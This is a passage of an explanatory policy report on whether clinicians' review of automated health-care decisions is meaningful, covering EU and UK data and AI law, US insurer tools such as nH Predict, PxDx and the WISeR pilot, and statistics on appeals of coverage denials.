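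The hospital has two replies. The first is that SCHUFA involved three parties, and the Court reasoned partly that the bank could not explain a score somebody else had calculated. A hospital that runs its own triage software is responsible for both the score and the wait, so the patient knows whom to ask. This narrows the gap in protection, but the nurse's role in the decision stays the same.

The second reply is better. A high rate of agreement does not show that the nurse relied on the score, because she may have assessed the patient herself and reached the same answer. Suppose she agrees with the software about 97 of 100 patients and correctly overrules it on the other three. If the software was wrong only about those three, she is an excellent reviewer. If it was wrong about ten, she missed seven mistakes.

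A court would therefore need to know more than the rate. It could ask whether the nurse records her own assessment before she sees the score, how long she spends with the patient, and how often she changes levels that later prove wrong. A hospital whose nurses see the score first, confirm it in seconds and miss most of its errors would probably struggle to show that a person made the decision.

Regulators have also acted against risk scores in health care on other grounds. In December 2022 Italy's data protection authority fined three local health authorities in Friuli Venezia Giulia €55,000 each over their use of an algorithm to identify patients at high risk of complications from Covid-19. The regulator found that they had no adequate legal basis, had not properly informed the patients and had not assessed the risks beforehand. Those failings would have been unlawful however carefully a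 doctor reviewed the results, so the fines give little guidance on how much a reviewer must do.

### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

Britain's replacement for Article 22 took full effect on 5 February 2026. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Erskine-Fox describes it as a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system that relies on safeguards. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, an organisation may usually let software make a significant decision alone, but it must tell the person about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it.

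The act treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision results from profiling, which means using software to evaluate a person's health, work performance or other characteristics. Scoring a patient for triage is profiling, so a nurse's heavy reliance on the score would count against a hospital's claim that the nurse was meaningfully involved.

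The same act contains a weaker test for the intelligence services. The rules on automated decisions do not apply to them if the process gives a human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence the result. A hospital process in which a nurse could override the system but never did would pass that test. Parliament did not choose this test for hospitals, which suggests that an unused opportunity to intervene is not enough there.

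With Parliament's approval, UK ministers may make regulations specifying that a certain kind of human involvement is or is not meaningful, so a future government could require a minimum review or declare a quick confirmation sufficient. The ICO opened a consultation on updated guidance in March 2026.

The old restriction survives for decisions based even partly on health data. These still require explicit consent, or a substantial public interest together with a contractual need or legal authority. Public Law Project objected in its *Written evidence for the Data (Use and Access) Bill Public Bill Committee* that the bill abolished the previous right except for such specially protected data. In hospitals, patients therefore keep most of their protection, but staff lose some of theirs. For example, the time a nurse spends on an alert is not health data, so a British hospital may now let software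 alone cut her shifts based on such times, provided it offers the safeguards. An EU hospital could do this only if the decision fell under one of Article 22's exceptions.

### The AI Act's duties on makers and users

Under the GDPR, a real human decision takes a case outside Article 22. The AI Act instead attaches duties to "high-risk" systems, and the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that a system's intended purpose determines whether it is high-risk. A company can't avoid the classification by adding a requirement for human involvement. Systems that do narrow tasks, such as procedural or preparatory work, are exempt unless they profile people, so most software that scores individual patients seems not to qualify for the exemption.

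Article 14 requires the company that supplies the system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. This includes being able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence shows it to be wrong.

Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. Together the two articles cover most of what makes a review meaningful. Neither expressly requires that reviewers have enough time, although a hospital that gave one nurse three hundred alerts a shift would probably be failing to give her the support Article 26 requires.

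Article 86 of the EU AI Act lets a person affected by a decision based on a high-risk AI system's output ask the organisation using the system for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on her and she considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for organisations that use AI, stresses that it applies even when a human took part in the decision. A patient who can't use Article 22 of the GDPR because a doctor made the final decision may therefore still be entitled to an explanation.

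The act classifies a system as high-risk if it has a use on a list of sensitive uses or if it is a product that already needs an outside body's approval under EU safety law. A lawyer quoted in *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* (Eglovitch, 2026) says the product category includes medical devices from roughly Class IIa upward, but not simple devices that manufacturers certify themselves. Patients' right to an explanation covers only the listed uses.

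| Use of software | High-risk? | Duties start | Explanation under Article 86? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking patients in an emergency department | Yes, listed | December 2027 | Yes |
| Deciding eligibility for public health services | Yes, listed | December 2027 | Yes |
| Assessing risk or setting prices for health insurance | Yes, listed | December 2027 | Yes |
| Refusing a claim on a private health policy | Apparently not | No date | No |
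| Diagnosing patients or predicting deterioration, as a Class IIa device or higher | Yes, as a product | August 2028 | Only if also a listed use |
| Monitoring and evaluating staff | Yes, listed | December 2027 | Yes |
| Managing appointments | No | No date | No |

The omission in the fourth row is surprising. The list mentions risk assessment and pricing in health insurance but not claims, so the closest European equivalent of American utilization review seems to fall outside it when a private insurer does the review, unless the insurer acts for a public authority. The GDPR still applies.

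Emergency triage software can be high-risk by both routes. Osborne Clarke's *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026) reports that software that only ranks patients is high-risk as a listed use, and that a triage tool that also qualifies as a medical device must also comply with device law. The alert about the stroke patient on the ward would more likely be high-risk only as a product. The hospital would then have to provide competent oversight, but the patient would have no right under Article 86 to learn what part the alert played in her care.

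### When the duties begin

The duties on high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) enacted it days before the deadline. Articles 14 and 26 now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 to products such as medical devices. The official reasons were that national authorities and technical standards were not ready. By October 2026 only the standard on quality management had appeared, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), which Parliament's researchers keep up to date.

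The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act formally began to apply in August 2026, because the amended timetable, reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, does not postpone it. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems do not yet apply. A patient who asks for an explanation under the Act today will probably have to wait until December 2027.

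Many systems may remain exempt even after the duties begin. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a high-risk system already on the market by then falls within the act only if its design later changes significantly. This test applies to the model rather than to each copy, so a private hospital could buy an unchanged older triage system in 2029 and remain outside these rules. Systems intended for public authorities are treated less leniently, so the act may cover many public hospitals.

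Medical devices could also end up with different rules. The 2026 regulation lets the Commission limit AI Act requirements where device law already provides equivalent protection. A separate proposal from December 2025 would go further by moving the AI requirements for devices into device law.

### What a clinician can claim

A triage nurse who thinks a score is wrong can't invoke Article 22 of the GDPR on her own behalf, because the decision is about the patient. The AI Act comes closer to protecting her because it requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system have the ability and authority to disregard its output. But the hospital chooses those people, and it may choose a committee or specialist team instead of the bedside nurse. She can complain to a regulator if the hospital breaks the rules. Neither law gives clinicians a general right to depart from a recommendation or forbids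 an employer from holding a particular override against them.

A clinician's position is stronger when the software evaluates her own work. The GDPR's preamble lists performance at work among the things that profiling may evaluate, so if a hospital's software cut her shifts because she had spent eleven minutes on an alert, she would be the person with rights under Article 22. Drivers have already used the article in this way. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts by automated decision, because the company had not shown that its employees played more than a symbolic part in the process. A hospital could face the same argument if a ward manager only passes on the software's decision.

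The AI Act adds to these rights. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists employee monitoring, performance evaluation and task allocation among the Act's high-risk uses. Once the duties for these uses apply, an employer must inform workers and their representatives before introducing such a system, and a nurse could ask for an explanation of a decision that seriously affected her. German works councils, which employees elect, can also negotiate over monitoring.

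Patients' rights may also give clinicians some indirect protection. If a hospital orders its nurses to follow the triage score, it can hardly claim that they are making the decision. A patient could use the order as good evidence that software alone had decided how long he should wait. A hospital that wants to stay outside Article 22 therefore has a legal reason to let its nurses disagree with the score.

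## What happens when insurers' clinicians review automated recommendations

In the United States, a clinician normally signs a medical denial, as insurers point out. How much that signature means depends on the earlier steps, in which software affects which requests the clinician sees, when, and with which documents. There is enough public information to examine three systems: UnitedHealth's nH Predict, Cigna's PxDx, and WISeR, the federal pilot of AI-assisted prior authorization in traditional Medicare.

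### From the request to the letter

The stroke patient's request for rehabilitation starts at intake, where staff or software check that it is complete and has come to the right place. This check can end the request before anyone considers her condition. Under CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), contractors in the federal pilot dismiss a request that has an invalid Medicare number or lacks billing details. They don't review it for medical necessity, and the doctor must submit a new one. Since a dismissal is not formally a denial, a contractor's denial rate may not include it.

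Next, software approves the clear cases. Some Medicare Advantage plans told the government that approval was almost instantaneous when the criteria were very clear, according to CMS's *Medicare Program; Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services* (2025). The head of Humata Health, the pilot's contractor in Oklahoma, told Tahir that its system gives an "immediate yes" in 88 percent of the cases where the clinical data supports approval; the other 12 percent wait for a person.

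Suppose doctors submit 1,000 requests and 900 meet the criteria. At Humata's rate, the software approves 792 immediately and sends the other 208 to a reviewer. Of those, 108 meet the criteria, or about half, compared with 90% of all requests. If the reviewer treats the lack of instant approval as a bad sign and refuses half of the qualifying requests, 54 patients are wrongly denied coverage, even though the software itself denied no one.

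A hospital record can run to hundreds of pages, so software may select the passages relevant to the coverage criteria before a doctor reviews the case. If the software misses a therapist's note that the patient has recently improved, a careful doctor can make a sensible decision based on the wrong facts. Access to the full record helps only if the doctor has time to open it and a reason to doubt the summary.

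The way an insurer frames the clinician's task also matters. Before refusing a request, a contractor in the pilot must have a clinician review it and "confirm that it does not meet Medicare coverage criteria". The clinician therefore starts from a proposed refusal. Even for the same clinician with the same file, this is a different task from deciding the case afresh, before seeing the software's output.

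The last step is the letter, which in the pilot must explain the refusal in detail and tell the doctor how to resubmit the request or ask for a peer-to-peer review. But neither the doctor nor the patient can tell from the letter how long the reviewer spent on the case.

### nH Predict and the length of a nursing stay

Suppose the plan refuses rehabilitation and the stroke patient settles for the nursing facility. If her insurer is UnitedHealth, a subsidiary called naviHealth manages the stay, and its nH Predict software uses data from past patients like her to estimate how long she will need to stay. The software also predicts how much function she will regain, how much therapy she needs, what help she will need at home and how likely she is to return to hospital. This is the company's own description, from UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to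 Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). The company says it does not use the tool for inpatient rehabilitation facilities, so by its account nH Predict would have played no part in the refusal of rehabilitation.

About 1,500 care coordinators, who are nurses, physical therapists and other licensed professionals, follow naviHealth's patients through their stays. Coordinators may approve more days but may not refuse them. They refer doubtful cases to roughly 122 medical directors, all of whom are physicians. According to UnitedHealth Group, only these physicians deny coverage, and they apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict.

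Even if all of that is true, the tool can still affect when coverage ends, because the company acknowledges that coordinators use it to help schedule their reviews. If two patients are recovering at the same pace but have predicted stays of 14 and 24 days, a coordinator who schedules each review two days before the predicted discharge will review the first patient's coverage on day 12 and the second's on day 22. The physician who ends the first patient's coverage may never have seen the prediction. The company adds that coordinators use their own clinical judgment to set the schedule, which would limit this effect if they are free in practice to depart from the software's dates.

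The health news outlet STAT reported in November 2023 that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 3 percent of the predicted length, then tightened the target to 1 percent that year. Employees who missed it risked discipline, according to STAT. One percent of a 20-day stay is less than five hours. Nobody can forecast recovery from a stroke that exactly, so a target like this would measure how closely staff followed the tool rather than their skill. If the target applied to a coordinator's average, she could give one patient extra days only by shortening other patients' stays. UnitedHealth denied that it gave employees incentives to use the tool to deny care.

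In October 2024 the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reported that UnitedHealth had denied 10.9 percent of prior authorization requests for post-acute care (care after a hospital stay) in 2020 and 22.7 percent in 2022. Its denial rate for nursing facilities in 2022 was about nine times the 2019 rate. UnitedHealth had begun handing these requests to naviHealth in July 2019.

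These figures are better evidence against naviHealth's management of care as a whole than against nH Predict, although people often cite them against the tool. They measure refusals before a stay begins, whereas the tool's main use is to plan reviews during the stay. The overall rate also includes rehabilitation facilities, where the company says it does not use the tool. naviHealth also brought its own coordinators, physicians and procedures, any of which could have raised the denial rate. But the company's defence is incomplete, because it says that coordinators have not used nH Predict in prior authorization since May 2023. This implies that they used it there before, quite possibly in the years the Senate staff examined.

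The estate of Gene Lokken and other patients and families sued UnitedHealth in November 2023, alleging that it used nH Predict in place of physicians to deny care. In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed five of their seven claims because federal Medicare law displaces state law on such matters. The two remaining claims, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith, rest on UnitedHealth's coverage documents, where the company told members that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions. The court can examine whether UnitedHealth kept that promise without ruling on what Medicare should have covered.

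This makes the case narrower than its publicity suggests. The patients could win without the court deciding that any of them needed another day of care, and they could lose even if the decisions were poor, as long as a physician made each one. The hard question would be whether a physician who followed the tool's recommendation "made" the decision in the sense promised in the documents.

On 9 March 2026, a magistrate judge decided what evidence the patients could demand from UnitedHealth. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) requires the company to produce its policies for nursing facility claims since 2017, documents on how nH Predict works and whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' decisions, and any savings the company projected on post-acute care when it bought naviHealth. It must also produce records of its internal AI board's review of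 the tool. UnitedHealth had offered documents on the medical directors but objected to producing personnel records more widely. The court ordered it to produce evaluations, pay and disciplinary records since November 2017 for all post-acute care coordinators and for medical directors who make recommendations on such care.

The court let the company withhold nH Predict's source code, data and rules, along with the medical guidelines behind them. It also refused the patients' requests for general financial data and for documents on rehabilitation facilities. The patients may still learn whether a coordinator who disagreed with nH Predict was penalized, but they will find it harder to show that the predictions were wrong.

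The order refers to the Senate report as having "confirmed" that denials more than doubled, but this explains why documents are relevant and is not a finding that the tool caused the rise. The court also left open whether UnitedHealth uses nH Predict to make coverage decisions. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Motion to Amend* (2026), filed in August, calls that allegation false and notes that nobody had yet given a deposition on the facts. The patients have until 31 December 2026 to ask for class certification, which would let them sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) schedules the case to be ready for trial in December 2027.

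Of the four conditions for meaningful review, UnitedHealth can offer the most evidence for competence. Its medical directors are licensed physicians who train for eight to twelve weeks under specialists in each type of facility. The company also says that they have the patient's clinical information, but it has not said publicly how long they spend on a case. The most serious allegations are about authority, and they concern the coordinators more than the physicians. In principle, letting coordinators approve care but not deny it protects the patient. But if the target that STAT described was real, extending a stay could count against a coordinator, while referring the case to a physician could not.

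### PxDx and the batch signature

Cigna's PxDx system, short for "procedure to diagnosis", deals mostly with bills for care patients have already received. The software checks whether the diagnosis on a claim is on Cigna's list of accepted diagnoses for that procedure. If it isn't, the claim joins a batch of refusals for a company doctor to sign.

In March 2023, the nonprofit news organisation ProPublica reported, based on internal Cigna records, that the company's doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor told its reporters that signing fifty refusals took about ten seconds and that the doctors did not open the patients' files.

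At an average of 1.2 seconds per claim, the doctors could have reviewed only a small fraction of the 300,000 claims carefully. At that rate, all the claims together take 100 hours, but spending five minutes on just one claim in a hundred would have taken 250 hours.

Cigna replied that PxDx is a simple sorting tool that contains no artificial intelligence and speeds up payment for common, inexpensive tests. It also said that no one lost care, because the review came after the treatment. None of these replies shows that a doctor read anything before signing. The claim that no one lost care is partly right, but a patient can still end up with the bill, and a doctor who goes unpaid for a test has a reason not to order it next time. Whether PxDx counts as AI makes little difference to the patient, and it would make no difference under California's current law, which is not limited to AI.

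Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023. In March 2025 the judge let part of the case proceed, holding that they had plausibly alleged a breach of the plan's terms, which required a medical director to decide whether care was necessary. A judge at that stage assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, so the ruling does not establish what Cigna's doctors did. It does suggest that a doctor's signature may not be enough when a plan says a doctor will make the decision.

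If ProPublica's account is accurate, PxDx gives doctors so little information and time that their expertise and authority hardly matter. Even an excellent specialist with full power to approve every claim could not usefully review one in 1.2 seconds, so the software makes the decision and the doctor only signs it.

### How many doctors a real review would need

Insurers could object that no insurer has enough doctors to read every file. KFF counted about 4.1 million requests that Medicare Advantage plans fully or partly denied in 2024. The table provides a rough check of the objection, based on the assumption that a reviewer works 1,800 hours a year and costs the insurer $300,000.

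| Time per denial | Total hours a year | Full-time reviewers | Cost per denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 seconds | 1,367 | Fewer than one | 6 cents |
| 1 minute | 68,333 | 38 | $2.80 |
| 10 minutes | 683,333 | 380 | $28 |
| 30 minutes | 2,050,000 | 1,139 | $83 |

At the speed ProPublica reported, one doctor could sign a year's Medicare Advantage denials for the whole country in about nine months. If doctors spent ten minutes on each denial, the work would take about 380 of them and cost about $114 million a year. Those figures are too low, because reviewers also need time for the requests they approve. If they approved half of what they read, insurers would need about 760 doctors.

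Reading the file before refusing a nursing facility stay is still affordable at $28 or even $83, because a stay costs about $16,000. UnitedHealth doesn't seem obviously short of physicians either. At ten minutes a case, naviHealth's 122 medical directors could review about 1.3 million cases a year, though they may not get that long.

The objection is stronger for PxDx. Spending $28 of a doctor's time to review a claim for a $40 blood test makes little sense, and Cigna is entitled to automate such small claims. But if it does, it should say that software refused the claim. It could also send mismatched claims back to the doctor who ordered the test, since the only problem with some of them is presumably a wrong diagnosis code.

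### WISeR and contractors who earn from denials

WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) has applied since January 2026 to 13 kinds of service in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The services include steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for wounds. One technology company handles the approval requests in each state. A doctor can ask for approval in advance or treat the patient first, in which case Medicare holds the claim until the company has reviewed it.

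The government has a real problem to solve. Federal investigators found that Medicare's spending on skin substitutes rose nearly 700 percent in two years. These products accounted for $10.3 billion of the $12.3 billion that traditional Medicare spent in 2024 on the services the pilot covers, according to KFF figures in Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care*. But Abe Sutton, the official in charge, told Tahir that only a small percentage of providers commit waste, fraud or abuse.

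The contractors' pay is the most controversial part of the design. A contractor earns nothing for approving a request. For each request it refuses, CMS takes the average Medicare payment for that service in the area, subtracts a discount for refusals that would have happened anyway, and pays the contractor 25 percent of the rest, adjusted for quality. If the average payment is $2,000 and the discount is 5 percent, the contractor earns $475 for the refusal, or $427.50 if it has the worst possible quality score.

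CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* defends the payment formula. A clinician must review every refusal. The agency audits decisions and can withhold payment or remove a contractor. It pays the contractor only once per patient for a given service, however often the doctor resubmits, and the contractor bears the cost of every further review. If a resubmission or an appeal succeeds, the contractor loses the fee.

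These safeguards work only when the doctor disputes the refusal. Suppose a contractor wrongly refuses the $2,000 procedure. If the doctor resubmits and wins, the contractor pays for one more review, about $28 on the earlier estimate. If the doctor gives up, the contractor keeps $475. At those amounts, wrongful refusals are profitable if more than about 6 percent of doctors give up. That threshold rises to 26 percent if each dispute takes an hour of a reviewer's time, and it is higher for cheaper procedures. Audits could change this calculation, but the quality score can reduce payments by only 10 percent. Removal from the programme is a much bigger threat, if contractors believe that CMS would carry it out.

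The agency's own actuary warned in internal documents that contractors had "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible", according to *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used* in HEALTH CARE un-covered. The source is an advocacy newsletter that wants the WISeR pilot to end, and the warning does not prove that contractors acted on the incentive. Nebraska forbids insurers to reward individual reviewers for denials, but WISeR rewards the reviewers' employer for them.

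The clinician who reviews a refusal must have relevant expertise, according to CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*. Doctors still describe refusals that misread the record. James Webb, a radiologist in Oklahoma, told Tahir that a refusal cited a patient's numbness, although he had documented four times that the patient had none. An Arizona doctor requested an injection in the neck and received a refusal about the middle of the back. Doctors suspect that the AI invents or garbles information, but Humata's chief executive says he has heard of no such errors. These are individual complaints, and a tired human can make the same mistakes. But if the doctors are right about the records, the clinician required to review the refusal either did not check the stated reason against the record or checked it badly.

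Human review may be more useful in Texas. Healthcare Dive describes a lawsuit that relies on reporting by *The Washington Post*, according to which 62 percent of requests there were approved at first and 84 percent after a person reviewed them. If these figures are right, reviewers approved more than half of the requests that had initially failed, which would be evidence that they do reach different decisions and that the first stage delays many good requests. But HEALTH CARE un-covered's *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare* describes the 62 percent as the share approved on the physician's first try, so some of the later approvals may have come from better paperwork rather than a closer reading of the same file. The Texas contractor, Cohere Health, says it uses its technology only to automate approvals and never to deny care, which is compatible with either explanation.

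The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the pilot's internal records and has published many of them. They show that two contractors refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months and that one of them, Virtix Health in Washington, refused more than it approved. Seven or eight full-time reviewers could have spent ten minutes on each of those refusals, so the volume does not excuse careless review. The records do not show whether the high refusal rate reflects careless review, many requests for unjustified care, or doctors who had not yet learned what paperwork the contractor wanted.

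The evidence of delays is clearer. Contractors are supposed to answer requests within three days, but many took longer, and one went unanswered for 83 days. Providers in Ohio wrote of patients crying in pain while waiting. The contractor there, Innovaccer, had warned CMS a month before the launch that its software was not ready and that the company would approve every request until the software was ready. Earlier in the year, the University of Washington's hospitals had nearly 100 patients waiting for spinal injections.

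Faulty portals and billing problems caused some of these delays, as PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* points out, so the AI was not responsible for all of them. Virtix acknowledged procedural problems in the first months and called them a natural part of any pilot, according to OPB's *Washington seniors face denied, delayed care under AI Medicare review program* (2026). Within three months, CMS sent at least four of the six contractors requests for information or for plans to correct their performance, TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reports. Those requests dealt with late answers, technical failures and poor communication, which are much easier for an agency to detect than a clinician's hasty agreement.

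The pilot has reduced use of the services it targets. Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett compared the six states with the rest of the country before and after the launch. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) reports that spinal steroid injections fell by 15.0 percent relative to their pre-launch level, and the other targeted services by 19.5 percent. Neprash said they could not yet tell whether the care patients no longer received was wasteful or necessary.

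Both CMS and its critics can therefore cite the fall as support, because it could result from a contractor blocking only useless procedures or from one wearing down patients who needed treatment. The figures cover only six months, so some of the missing injections may have been late. Others may have been given in other states. Bill Curry, an Oklahoma cattle farmer who gets injections for back pain, says he might go to Kansas to avoid the approval process. That would lower the count in a pilot state and raise it in a comparison state, even though his care was the same. To know whether the clinicians' review works, somebody would have to reread a sample of refused requests without knowing the outcome, and then track what happened to the patients.

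The Government Accountability Office concluded in May that CMS should have submitted the pilot to Congress before starting it, as Fu reports in *Medicare AI program made them suffer in pain. Now they want answers*, but over the summer Senate Republicans defeated an attempt to end it. CMS plans to add more services, and a June 2025 planning document that EFF obtained lists air ambulances, MRI scans and cancer treatment as possibilities. The pilot now excludes emergency care and services where delay would pose a substantial risk. If it expands to more urgent care, delays could cause harm that a later approval would not undo.

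## Appeals against denials and what their results show

The stroke patient's plan has refused to pay for a rehabilitation facility. She can challenge the refusal in several steps, and the insurer itself decides the first two.

### From a phone call to a federal court

The quickest way to object is often a peer-to-peer review, in which the treating doctor argues the case by phone with a doctor who works for the insurer. The treating doctor can raise facts missing from the record, such as the three flights of stairs up to the patient's flat. State law or the plan's policy determines when the call takes place. Texas insurers must offer it before they issue a denial, with a Texas-licensed physician in the same or a similar specialty, according to the Texas Department of Insurance's *FAQ on preauthorization exemptions*. The treating doctor normally has one working day to accept. If the patient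 is already in hospital, the insurer may have only 24 hours to decide. Under rules the department proposed in 2026, an insurer with so little time would have to try in good faith to arrange the call but could not delay its decision for it.

The first formal step in Medicare Advantage is an internal appeal, called a reconsideration. If the plan refused the care as medically unnecessary, federal rules require a physician who took no part in that decision to reconsider it. The plan has 30 days to answer a standard request for care and 72 hours to answer an expedited one, according to CMS's *Reconsideration by the Medicare Advantage (Part C) Health Plan*. The plan must expedite the appeal if a physician asks it to.

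A Medicare Advantage plan that upholds any part of its refusal must send the file to an outside contractor for review, even if the patient does not ask. CMS's *Reconsideration by Part C Independent Review Entity (IRE)* names C2C Innovative Solutions as the contractor since May 2026. For requests for care, C2C has the same time limits as the plan. On the expedited route, the stroke patient could therefore wait six days for both decisions, plus the time it takes to forward the file. The standard route could take about two months. She is in the hospital, so only the expedited route is much use to her.

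The later stages are slower and have minimum amounts, which are listed in CMS's *Medicare Managed Care* appeals chart. Any party to the external review except the insurer may appeal the result to a judge, according to CMS's *Hearing by an Administrative Law Judge (ALJ)*, so the insurer must comply if C2C decides for the patient.

| Step in Medicare Advantage | Who may start it | Time to file | Who decides | Does it bind the insurer? |
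|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer-to-peer review | Treating clinician | Varies by state and plan | Insurer's clinician | The insurer makes the decision |
| Internal appeal | Patient, her representative or her physician | 65 days | The plan | The insurer makes the decision |
| External review | Automatic if the plan upholds its refusal | None needed | C2C | Yes |
| Hearing, for at least $200 | Patient's side only | 60 days | Administrative law judge | Yes, unless the insurer appeals |
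| Medicare Appeals Council | Either side | 60 days | The council | Yes, unless a court changes it |
| Federal court, for at least $1,960 | Either side | 60 days | Federal judge | Yes, subject to further appeal |

People with private coverage from an employer or a state marketplace generally have 180 days to file an internal appeal. After a final refusal, they must request external review themselves within four months, and the result binds the insurer.

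Most of these rights belong to the patient. Her treating doctor may file the internal appeal for her, whether or not he has a contract with the plan, but must notify her first, according to the American College of Allergy, Asthma and Immunology's *Medicare Advantage appeals process explained*. In its instructions to plans, C2C lets a treating physician act without a formal appointment only if the patient has not yet had the care or the case is expedited. The doctor's own rights are narrower. He can insist on the 72-hour deadline, and in states such as Texas and Nebraska he can have a peer-to-peer review when state law governs the plan. If the patient drops the appeal, he cannot continue it to have his judgment upheld. Even if she wins, the insurer can still refuse the same treatment to his next patient.

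### How often people appeal, and how often they win

Medicare Advantage insurers decided 52.8 million prior authorization requests in 2024, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). They denied 4.1 million (7.7 percent) in full or in part. Patients and doctors appealed 11.5 percent of those denials, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7 percent of the denials appealed.

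An insurer's denial rate is a weaker measure of its strictness than it appears. UnitedHealth refused 12.8 percent of requests and Elevance only 4.2 percent, but UnitedHealth received 1.0 request per member and Elevance 3.0, so each refused about 13 requests per 100 members. Humana also refused 13 per 100 members, and Centene refused 36. Elevance's denial rate is low partly because it requires approval so often, presumably including for care it nearly always approves.

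The figures for 2025 look much worse. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that Medicare Advantage insurers denied 12 percent of standard prior authorization requests, Medicaid managed care plans 14 percent, and insurers on the federal marketplace 18 percent. The overturn rates on appeal were 67, 47 and 43 percent, respectively.

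It would be a mistake to conclude that Medicare Advantage denials rose by half in a year. For 2024, KFF used the counts that insurers file with CMS, so every request has equal weight. For 2025 it used percentages from insurers' own websites, which often come without counts, and weighted them by membership. It included only the six largest Medicare Advantage insurers, with 69 percent of members, and left expedited requests out of the 12 percent. (The insurers denied 10 percent of those.)

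The choice of weighting can change a combined denial rate considerably. If UnitedHealth and Elevance had equal numbers of members and the request and denial rates they reported for 2024, their combined denial rate would be 8.5 percent weighted by membership and 6.4 percent with every request counted equally. The first figure is a third higher, although the number of denials is the same.

The overturn rates differ for similar reasons. The 2024 figure covers only the insurer's own reconsideration, but CMS now advises insurers to combine all levels of appeal, including external review. CMS seems to have added this advice in early 2026, so some insurers may not have followed it when they calculated their 2025 figures.

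The three markets in the 2025 analysis are easier to compare with one another, although their patients and services differ. Medicare Advantage insurers reverse more denials, possibly in part because an outside reviewer automatically examines any they uphold. Federal investigators have suggested that this gives insurers a reason to look closely at the first appeal. If so, external review helps even patients whose cases never reach it.

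Outside reviewers also reverse many denials in some programmes. In recent years, roughly 70 percent of California patients who sought independent review through the state's managed care regulator obtained the treatment they had been denied. That figure includes cases in which the insurer approved the treatment before the reviewers ruled, and it covers only patients who persisted. Medicare's contractor receives every denial that a plan upholds on appeal, roughly 91,000 based on 2024 figures, including those the patient would have dropped. A lower reversal rate in Medicare would therefore not show that its contractor was less fair than California's reviewers.

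Appeal success rates also vary by type of service. In traditional Medicare, where the government's contractors review a short list of services, 28.7 percent of first-level appeals succeeded in 2022. The rate was 63.9 percent for medical equipment and supplies but 26.3 percent for ambulance transport. An insurer's overall rate could therefore change with the mix of services appealed, even if its reviewers' accuracy stayed the same.

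### What an overturn rate can prove

Insurers reversed 80.7 percent of the denials that were appealed, or about 380,000 of roughly 470,000. Those reversals make up 9 percent of all 4.1 million denials. The 80.7 percent rate does not show what share of all denials were wrong, because nobody appealed the other 3.6 million. The total number of wrongful denials depends mainly on how many of those were wrong.

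| Assumed share of unappealed denials that were wrong | Total wrongful denials | Share of all denials | Share of all requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 percent | 380,000 | 9 percent | 0.7 percent |
| 20 percent | 1.1 million | 27 percent | 2.1 percent |
| 80 percent | 3.3 million | 80 percent | 6.2 percent |

The overturn rate is 80.7 percent in every row of the table. The table counts every overturned denial as wrongful and every upheld denial as right, and both assumptions are generous to the insurers' appeal reviewers.

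Unappealed denials may be either more or less justified than appealed ones. A doctor with little time will probably appeal her strongest cases and leave the weaker ones. But patients who are very ill or have no one to help them may also abandon strong cases. Between 2019 and 2024, the share of denials that people appealed rose from 7.5 to 11.5 percent, while the overturn rate stayed above 80 percent. If the additional appeals had been much weaker, the overturn rate should have fallen, unless the denials themselves had become less justified. This is some evidence that the additional appeals were strong too, but we can infer little from it about the 88 percent of denials that nobody appealed.

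A better method is to have independent experts reread the files for a random sample of denials. The federal health department's inspector general did this for a 2022 report, using 250 prior authorization denials that large Medicare Advantage insurers issued in one week of June 2019. The reviewers found that 13 percent of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules. At that rate, about 530,000 of the 2024 denials would have been wrong, which is much closer to the table's top row than to its bottom row. But the sample predates the 2024 rule on coverage criteria, and software may have changed which requests insurers refuse.

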